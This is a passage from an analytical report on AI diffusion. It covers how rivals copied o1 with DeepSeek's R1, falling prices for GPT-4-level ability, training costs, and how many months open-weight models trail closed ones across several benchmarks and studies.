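By then OpenAI had released the stronger full version of o1, and DeepSeek compared R1 with that version. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition for school students, against 79.2% for o1, and that the two were almost level on competitive programming. o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5% on graduate-level science questions and by 47.0% to 30.1% on a test of factual recall. It scored higher than R1 on six of the eleven tests with scores for both. A developer's choice of tests usually favours its own model, but Lee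 (2025), in *I spent two days testing DeepSeek R1*, also found R1 almost as good as o1.

The length of the lag depends heavily on which dates are compared. The o1 version in DeepSeek's comparison dates from 17 December 2024, only five weeks before R1. But press reports in November 2023 already described an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning. If that project grew into o1, OpenAI's lead in the underlying method may have been 14 months or more.

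### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model it had trained to predict text, and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check. In mathematics a program compares the final answer with the correct one, and in coding it runs the model's program on test cases. The model tries each problem 16 times. A method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compares each attempt with the others in its group,

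*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, by amounts that depend on these values. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the problem teaches the model nothing about which answers to prefer. The usual alternative needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the rewards. GRPO saves that expense.

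Without being shown how to reason, the model gave longer answers and checked its work more often as training went on. Its score on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the answers from this first version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore collected a few thousand examples of clear reasoning, many of them edited from R1-Zero's output, and trained V3-Base on them before repeating the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 worked solutions and added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing. It then trained V3-Base on all of these and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

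Eighteen core contributors did this work. DeepSeek didn't publish its training data, and people at OpenAI suspected that it had trained R1 on their models' outputs. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples but acknowledged that V3-Base had learned from web pages containing text generated by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper. He couldn't rule out such copying but thought that other labs' replications showed the recipe could work without it.

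### How much R1 cost

The same article's subheading put the cost of R1 at $300,000. That figure covers only the reasoning stage, which took 147,000 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each, or $294,000. Training V3-Base cost about $5.3 million, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, so the reasoning stage was only about 5% of the combined cost.

The combined $5.6 million covers only the successful runs and leaves out experiments, failed attempts, data and salaries. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* found that final training runs used a minority of research compute at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Cottier assumed that a whole project uses two to five times the compute of its final run, which would put R1 at roughly $11 million to $28 million before salaries. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost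 just $294,000* reports higher estimates, ranging from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for V3 alone.

Comparing training compute is fairer to both companies. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as many. The figure for o1 is speculative, because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards. If it is right, DeepSeek did use much less compute, but partly because it came later. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* points out that when V3 beat GPT-4o in December 2024, GPT-4o was seven months old and better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to train models of its quality.

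### How the knowledge travelled

Published papers are the most obvious way for methods to spread. GPT-3's imitators had OpenAI's account of the model and its research on how performance improves with scale, and later ones could also read about methods for spreading a training run over thousands of chips. A leader can keep its own methods secret, but a single follower can make that secrecy ineffective by publishing a method that works. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, but DeepSeek later published a working method, along with notes on approaches that had failed. *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry* describes how reasoning became a standard feature of most new language models during 2025.

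Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers, including the practical know-how that papers leave out. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and worked on Gopher. Several of GPT-3's creators left OpenAI to found Anthropic. An Epoch AI researcher heard that Anthropic had reproduced the idea behind o1 about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, so if this hearsay is accurate, release dates may reveal little about what rivals can already do.

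Experts can work from public hints instead of a paper, as Baek's group did with DeepMind's half-hour talk on AlphaFold 2. Rivals learned from the o1 announcement to use reinforcement learning and let the model think for longer, but they still had to find out which kind of reinforcement learning worked.

Just knowing that a capability is possible can help rivals copy it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which a second runner broke within seven weeks of Roger Bannister's record in 1954. Rivals who know that an approach works can put far more money into it than they would risk on a guess. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier estimates that knowing GPT-3 existed sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

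### Was o1 copied faster because it was easier?

| | GPT-3 | AlphaFold 2 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader had revealed | A detailed paper | A half-hour talk | The general approach |
| First rival to come close | Gopher, 7 months | RoseTTAFold, 5½ months | R1 preview, about 2 months |
| First comparable weights for outsiders | OPT-175B, 23 months | AlphaFold 2 itself, 7½ months | R1, 4.3 months |

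Rivals took less time to copy each successive system, even though the leaders revealed less each time. Cottier predicted in 2022, with 70% confidence, that the top labs would publish less, and they have. If publication mattered most, o1 should have been the hardest of the three to copy, but it took the least time.

o1 was probably the easiest of the three to copy for a developer that already had a good language model. GPT-3 required a training run larger than almost anyone had attempted, but o1's new stage came at the end of training, and DeepSeek's version of it ran on 512 chips for less than two weeks. There were also plenty of problems with checkable answers to train on. DeepSeek did less well where checking was slow. It made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because each test took so long, and R1 scored 53.3% to o1's 61.7% on one benchmark of practical coding.

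DeepSeek also had a head start. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, traces R1 to DeepSeek's work on GRPO, which the company published before o1 appeared. Epoch AI also concludes that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients during 2024, and that having a good base model was most of the difficulty. The 4.3 months measure how long DeepSeek took to finish R1, and a company starting from scratch in September 2024 would have needed far longer.

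Rivals now start copying a breakthrough sooner, and that part of the speed-up looks lasting. Meta waited about 16 months before starting on its copy of GPT-3, and Google doubted that such models were worth the expense. By 2024 every large developer was watching its rivals' releases and had people ready to respond, so such a long wait is unlikely to recur. How long the copying itself takes still depends on the breakthrough, and one that needs a much larger training run, or skills that are slow to test, could easily take rivals longer than o1 did. Three cases are too few to show a trend in copying time.

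Secrecy may also work better when a company hides a model's existence as well as how it was built, though a company that wants to sell the model can't hide it for long. All three leaders revealed their models, so rivals knew what to try to build. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research behind it, anyone else would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

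## How fast the price of GPT-4-level ability fell

Once rivals can copy an ability, customers can buy it elsewhere, and its price usually falls. GPT-4's level of ability is convenient to track because GPT-4 was the most capable public model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and dozens of later models with published prices have matched it on standard tests.

Providers charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of a word. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. Epoch AI combines these into a single price of $37.50 per million tokens, based on three input tokens for every output token. Summarizing 1,000 reports, with 3,000 tokens in each report and 1,000 in each summary, would take four million tokens and cost $150 at GPT-4's original price.

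The table gives the price per million tokens of the cheapest model in Epoch AI's data that scored at least as high as the original GPT-4.

| Date | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Short programs (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $37.50 | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| End of November 2023 | $15.00 | $15.00 | $0.75 |
| End of May 2024 | $0.13 | $2.19 | $0.50 |
| February 2025 | $0.12 | $0.18 | $0.10 |

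The prices fell at different speeds partly because GPT-4's scores were easier to match on some tests than on others. It got only 33% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options gets 25%. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo beat its HumanEval score within three months, though few people who used both models would have called them equals. GPT-4's 86% on MMLU was harder to match, so the MMLU column is probably the fairest of the three. By that measure, the office's summaries cost 72 cents in February 2025.

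The price had dropped to $0.05 by January 2026, according to the fund manager GSFM's *Inference Cost Of AI Models With GPT-4 Level Of Intelligence Or Higher* (2026). GSFM starts from the $60 output price and doesn't explain how it decided which models were as good as GPT-4, so its figure may not be fully comparable with Epoch AI's. If the two figures are comparable, the summaries cost 20 cents by then, and the fall in the MMLU price had slowed from a factor of about 17 a year up to February 2025 to a factor of less than 4 over the next eleven months.

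### Estimates of the yearly fall

In 2025 Epoch AI fitted trends to the lowest price per token for reaching several levels of performance on six benchmarks. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest drops were all recent, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

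Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, with the price falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. It notes that the 2025 analysis didn't account for the long outputs of reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to developers tuning their models to the tests. In one of its examples, a model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025, while a newer model needed about 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of three rather than nine.

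Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, which they revised in March 2026, avoided the problem with reasoning models by pricing whole tests instead of tokens. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged for them, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted

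ln(cost) = *a* + *b* · ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *c* · *t*

where *s* is the score as a fraction and *t* the time in years. The cost of a given score falls by a factor of *e*⁻ᶜ a year (with *e* the base of natural logarithms). This factor was 5.3 for GPQA Diamond, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5, and 11.7 for a mathematics competition, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, it was 4.7, but the study had so few prices that it couldn't rule out no fall at all.

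The study also estimates how much of the fall came from cheaper chips, better algorithms and competition. Any hosting company can offer an open-weight model, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of running it. For these models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Cheaper chips account for a factor of 1.4, which leaves 3.2 for better algorithms, including better training data and smaller models that do the work of larger ones. Prices fell by a further factor of 1.2 a year when closed models were included, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute mainly to shrinking profit margins. For the mathematics competition, the same calculation gives factors of 1.4 for chips, 3.3 for algorithms and 2.5 for competition. The estimate of 2.5 is the least certain, because closed developers may also have found savings that they kept secret.

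Prices fell fastest for the strongest models. The price of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) similarly finds that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years, or falls by a factor of 1.9 a year. GPT-4-level ability is now near the bottom of the market. If its price has kept falling by a factor of 1.7 a year since January 2026, it is about three cents in December.

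### The cost of training to a fixed level

Training a model of GPT-4's quality has also become much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year. Combined with the usual estimate that algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, this implies training costs fall by a factor of about 4.5 a year. If algorithms instead become 6 times more efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates from its capabilities index, costs fall by a factor of about 9 a year.

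OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Starting from $100 million, these rates imply that training an equally good model would have cost $2 million to $7 million by December 2024 and would cost $27,000 to $360,000 now. The 2024 estimate seems about right, since DeepSeek released V3, a better model than GPT-4, that month and put its training cost at about $5.6 million. The current estimate is more doubtful, because few developers have any reason to train a model that weak, and a small team may not get the full benefit of better algorithms.

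*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that small developers gain less from algorithmic progress than large ones. Most of the improvements it tested, such as better optimizers and activation functions, reduce compute by roughly the same fraction in small and large training runs. Together they cut the compute needed by a factor of less than ten. But the Transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grows with the size of the training run. In experiments with small models, a Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute an LSTM needed to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2023, the study estimates a 352-fold reduction for early Transformers. Training on more data relative to the size of the model cuts compute by a further factor of 3.7.

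The study estimates a total gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023. Multiplying 352 by 3.7 gives about 1,300, or 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is bold, since the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 has 175 billion. Both changes also came before GPT-4, so they can't explain why GPT-4-level ability has become cheaper since. But if later breakthroughs work the same way, rich developers will gain more from each one. They will also be the first to notice these breakthroughs, which may look unimpressive in small tests.

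The cost of training frontier models, meanwhile, rises by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to an estimate by Epoch AI.

### Running a recent frontier model at home

Someone with a good graphics card doesn't need to pay for tokens. The six-to-twelve-month lag given earlier for a single gaming card comes from an August 2025 analysis by Somala and Emberson at Epoch AI. They compared the best models small enough for such a card with the best models of any size. In July 2025, for example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

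The average lag was six or seven months on three of the four measures and twelve months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The longer lag on LMArena fits this, because developers can't tune a model to questions the public hasn't asked yet.

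A more recent forecast also suggests a longer lag. In a talk covered by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a gaming card would be able to run a model as good as GLM-5.2, one of the largest open-weight models, in about 18 months, an estimate Osman called conservative. The investor Tunguz claims that Google's Gemma 4 can already run on a phone and match GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4. But this comparison uses HumanEval, the same test on which GPT-3.5 Turbo overtook GPT-4.

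### Will cheap models converge on expensive ones?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that cheap models will catch up with the frontier. Falling prices for a fixed level of ability don't guarantee this, because the frontier keeps moving too. The paper compares a leader whose training budget grows by a factor of 3.6 every year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 each time. Both benefit from chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8.

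The argument depends on how a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls with effective compute *C*. They use a published estimate,

*L* = 1070 · *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7

No model can get its loss below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. Halving the rest of the loss takes almost 90 times as much compute. Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations. The meek developer's effective compute then grows by a factor of 3.9 a year and the leader's by a factor of 14. With these numbers, the formula gives the following losses.

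| Years | Leader's budget as a multiple of the meek one | Meek loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 67 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The leader's advantage peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the gap in spending keeps growing. By year 20 the leader would have to spend $110 trillion, about as much as the world produces in a year, for an advantage of 0.01. No leader can spend that much, and one that stopped increasing its budget would be easier to catch.

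In the three researchers' model, users on a fixed budget catch up with the frontier much sooner than developers on a fixed budget, because when running costs fall tenfold, a user can afford to run an AI model ten times as large, which would have taken about a hundred times as much compute to train. The researchers assumed that running costs fall by a factor of 9 a year. This was the lowest of Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, and it is still within the newer range of 5 to 10.

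The evidence available in 2025 was mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models. But a comparison by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, showed a gap that was either constant or growing.

### What a small gap in loss can hide

The argument's greatest weakness is that it is about loss, while buyers care about what a model can do. *Meek Models* acknowledges that a tiny improvement in loss can come with a large gain in an ability such as arithmetic, because only a small share of text requires it. The argument also assumes that models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. The reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1 rewards models for solving problems, which might take them well past anything in that text.

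*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by a team that includes the same three researchers. It proves that the meek model always catches up in the long run on a measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers, because both models end up close to the ceiling. On a measure without a ceiling, and under some mild conditions on the measure's shape, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and hardly any useful measure grows that slowly.

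The same ability can often be measured either way. Suppose one model makes a mistake in 1% of a task's steps and another in 0.1%. Their success rates on a single step, 99% and 99.9%, look nearly identical. But on a 500-step task where a single mistake means failure, the first model succeeds less than 1% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰) and the second 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰). The second can also do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

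Fogelson and colleagues argue that errors should be roughly proportional to avoidable loss, the part of the loss above the floor. The leader's avoidable loss is about half the meek model's after 3.3 years, a seventh after ten and a fiftieth after twenty. If the leader's model also makes a seventh as many mistakes after ten years, it can do tasks seven times as long, even though the gap in loss has more than halved since its peak. The steps of real tasks aren't independent, and a good agent notices and corrects some of its mistakes, so the exact numbers mean little. But a customer who wants a program to finish a week of work unsupervised could see the leader pull ahead while benchmark scores converge.

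Fogelson and colleagues expect some AI abilities to spread widely and others to stay with those who can afford the largest models. Chess shows both patterns. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so more computing power doesn't help against humans, but in a match between two chess programs, the stronger one still has the advantage. Some AI abilities become dangerous as soon as a model is good enough, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, and these would eventually reach developers with small budgets. There is no such threshold for the number of targets an attacker can hit at once, and more compute could keep raising it.

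*Meek Models* also assumes that everyone shares the same algorithms. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), find that proprietary techniques contribute as much as shared ones to making small models efficient. If leaders keep their techniques secret, the meek developer improves more slowly than in the table. The gap in loss still closes eventually as long as some progress is shared, but a lead that takes decades to close is long enough to gain any of the kinds of power discussed here.

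### Why bills rise while prices fall

The fall in prices applies to abilities that already exist. In the data they used to measure that fall, Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of getting the best available score on a test has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If a token costs a tenth as much but the best result takes a hundred times as many tokens, the result costs ten times as much. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get a high score from its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

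The share of recent progress that came from spending more on each answer varies by test. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the mathematics and software tests.

Agents plan, use other software and check their own work. They need even more tokens because they usually send everything they have read so far back to the model at every step. *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (Watkins, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot exchange. A study of eight frontier models put the figure for programming tasks at around a thousand times. In Watkins's example, the price of a unit of AI work falls from $1 to $0.10 while the job grows from one unit to fifty, so the bill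 rises from $1 to $5.

Uber used up its entire 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers started using a programming agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer each month, or $30 million to $120 million a year in total. Uber presumably thinks the work is worth it, and a rising bill doesn't mean worse value for money. But as bills rise, a small firm can't necessarily buy the same results as a large one, even when both have access to the same model.

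The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will last because reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well, and a developer can't spread the cost of those outputs over many users as it can with training. In its reply, Epoch AI accepts much of this but points out that the cost of any particular result soon falls, as smaller models learn to imitate larger ones and newer models reach the answer in fewer steps. It adds that this fall in cost may slow, because very small models may never make good agents and models trained by imitation tend to be brittle.

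Both can be right, since Ord is describing the newest results and Epoch AI is describing what happens to them afterwards. In Epoch AI's example, a job costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. If the price then falls tenfold each year, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If the price falls fivefold each year, it takes almost three years to reach $500. An intelligence agency that can pay $50,000 would therefore be two to three years ahead of a local newspaper that can pay $500, even if the developer gave both access on the same day.

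## How many months open-weight models trail closed ones

The local newspaper can download the best open-weight model, or pay a hosting company to run it, instead of waiting for closed models to get cheaper. Recent estimates put that model two to ten months behind the frontier. The estimates cover different models and dates, but they differ mainly because researchers use different tests and different rules for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up.

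### Epoch AI's daily average

Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. The average difference in score was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

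The four-month average lag depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from randomly resampled benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than its closed rival in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can still count. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score had to be higher than its rival's, the average lag would be six months.

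Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, shows how much the rule can matter. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so under the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, so there is a fair chance it was as good as Gemini 3 Pro.

The 8 points are also a reason to treat four months as a low estimate. Epoch AI compares them to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other.

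In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months and 7 points. That average covered almost three years, starting in January 2023. The newer average covers only five months, so the rise in the lag from three months to four could easily be a temporary fluctuation.

### How a lag grows between releases

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag at single dates, using the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka chose this index because it puts old and new models on one scale, while the firm's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from one version to the next.

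On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. The best closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, on 1 September.

Kimi's lag was shorter when it came out. Moonshot first offered the model through its own service on 23 October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*) and published the weights twelve days later.

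| Date | Event | Days since Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's level |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2026 | Moonshot starts selling access | 52 |
| 4 November 2026 | Moonshot publishes the weights | 64 |
| 3 December 2026 | No better open-weight model yet | 93 |
| 12 February 2027 | Next open-weight record, if it takes as long as the last one | 164 |

The last row is a projection that assumes another 100 days will pass without a better open-weight model. Moonshot had planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, the previous model in the series, on 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That was 100 days before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Another 100 days would raise the lag from 64 days to 164, with an average of 114 days, or almost four months, over that period. The lag grows by one day every day, even if the closed developers release nothing, so it is shortest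 for users of open-weight models on release day.

The 93-day figure is not a forecast of when an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5.2. The closed frontier gained at most 31 points over those three months, or about 10 a month. If open-weight models also gain 10 points a month, they will match Fable 5.2's score of 368 in early March 2027, when the closed frontier would be at about 400. If they gain 5 a month, they will match it in June.

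Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December with a score of 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days earlier, and the lag was 177 days by the time of Raschka's comparison. Ergo was only 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro but almost three months further behind closed models, because the best closed score jumps when a new model comes out and stays flat between releases.

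### Public and private tests

The analysis of 17 benchmarks introduced earlier measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. It doesn't combine the scores into an index.

Suppose the best closed score on a test jumps from 38% to 52% in June, passing thresholds at 40%, 45% and 50%. An open-weight model scores 46% in December. The lag is six months at both 40% and 45%, but the analysis counts this as one measurement because the same two models set both lags. The lag at 50% keeps growing, and the analysis leaves it out until an open-weight model reaches that score.

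This method produced about 110 measurements. In spring 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The researchers think the gap is smaller on public benchmarks because some open-weight developers train towards those tests or fail to remove test questions from their training data. They also suspect, though they call this speculation, that the gap in real work is larger still, because even private tests tend to resemble tasks that developers train on, and large closed developers learn more from paying customers.

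Several flaws in the method could exaggerate the gap. For example, testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and run its model through another hosting company, where faulty settings can lower its scores without anyone noticing. This would affect private benchmarks most, so it might partly explain why the gap is larger on them than on public ones.

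The first model to cross a threshold has also often had a lucky run. Testers usually try more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances at an early lucky result. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this may have raised OpenAI's scores on it.

Few benchmarks have results for enough open-weight and closed models, so the researchers relied on judgements about whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold first. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of these judgements, though the researchers overruled some. The researchers got almost the same results when they included only Chinese open-weight models, except before July 2024, when the Chinese lag was longer.

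### Two months behind or eight

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one benchmark to check that the model was working properly. CAISI chose its tests in advance and concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, the model looked as good as American models that were two months old.

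The scores show where the difference comes from.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% | 93% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 96% | 87% |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 81% | 73% |
| Abstract puzzles, non-public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% | not reported |
| Translating programs between languages, non-public (PortBench) | 44% | 78% | 41% |

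CAISI combined these and other results with a method from psychology, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻⁽ᶿ⁻ᵟ⁾)

where *e* is the base of natural logarithms. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro got about 800 points and GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so the odds differ by a factor of 3²·³, or about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

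The near-tie in mathematics doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained towards the test. Both models score close to 100%, so a better model could barely score higher. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, also does very well in mathematics and badly on PortBench. Large models may pull ahead on long and unfamiliar tasks, whichever company trains them. Either way, looking only at easy, public tests will lead people to underestimate closed models' lead.

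Kimi K3 shows a similar contrast. In July 2026, people comparing web pages built by different models preferred Kimi K3's to those of every closed model, but it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* describes it as far behind the best Western models in complex mathematics.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is just as uneven. Franzen reports that it beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 73% to 70% on a demanding test of business software. But in Moonshot's own comparison, it scored 38% on scientific computing tasks, against 68% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A laboratory and a web design firm using the same model could therefore trail their competitors by very different amounts.

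### Why tests from different years give different trends

A benchmark is most informative for a year or two. When it is new, most models score so low that luck can decide their order, and later they all score close to full marks. The choice of benchmarks can therefore change how far behind an old model appears to be.

The measured lag of DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, depends on the tests used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared 324 open-weight models on a 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, which uses hard, recent tests. DeepSeek V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used tests that were popular around the time DeepSeek V3 came out. On those, it scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, which was only seven months older.

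Cloutier and colleagues argue against using one set of benchmarks for the whole history of language models, so they divide it into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents, each with its own tests. They then measure how long open-weight models took to match each period's first closed model. In the reasoning period, this took 8.5 months, from o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated R1 in May 2025. The original R1 matched o1-preview on several individual tests but was 12 points short on the study's combined score.

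In the agent period, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each period.

The trend covers only three periods and depends on which model marks the start of each. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored lower than GPT-5.2 on the tests used, so it was easier to surpass. The leading developers have also sped up, from releasing a new model every 120 days on average in the reasoning period to every 51 days in the period of agents. The 8.5-month lag was about two release intervals, and the 4.8-month lag was nearly three. If each new model is as big an improvement as before, the followers are now further behind in capability, even though they are closer in time.

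In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimates that Kimi K3 was probably six months behind the closed frontier and at least four, which is "less months than before, but the months are denser now".

Even a current index can mislead when its publisher replaces some of the tests. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index and came fourth, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put its score at 46 or 47, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. The model was the same, so the score probably fell because the index had changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the Progress Index that Raschka used avoids this problem by using item response theory to estimate general capability across all of the firm's tests.

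### Has the gap narrowed since R1?

Measurements made since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 conflict on whether the gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed. The release persuaded many people that open-weight models had almost caught up.

| Measurement | Around the time of R1 | Most recent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka (lag on release day) | 4.3 months (R1) | 2.1 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) | Narrower |
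| yaroslavvb (lag on release day) | 9.8 months (DeepSeek V3) | 3.4 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) | Narrower |
| Cloutier and colleagues (first model of each period) | 8.5 months | 4.8 to 6 months | Narrower |
| Epoch AI (daily average) | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Slightly wider |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, public tests | Lowest point | 4 to 6 months | Wider |
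| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, private tests | Lowest point | 8 to 10 months | Wider |

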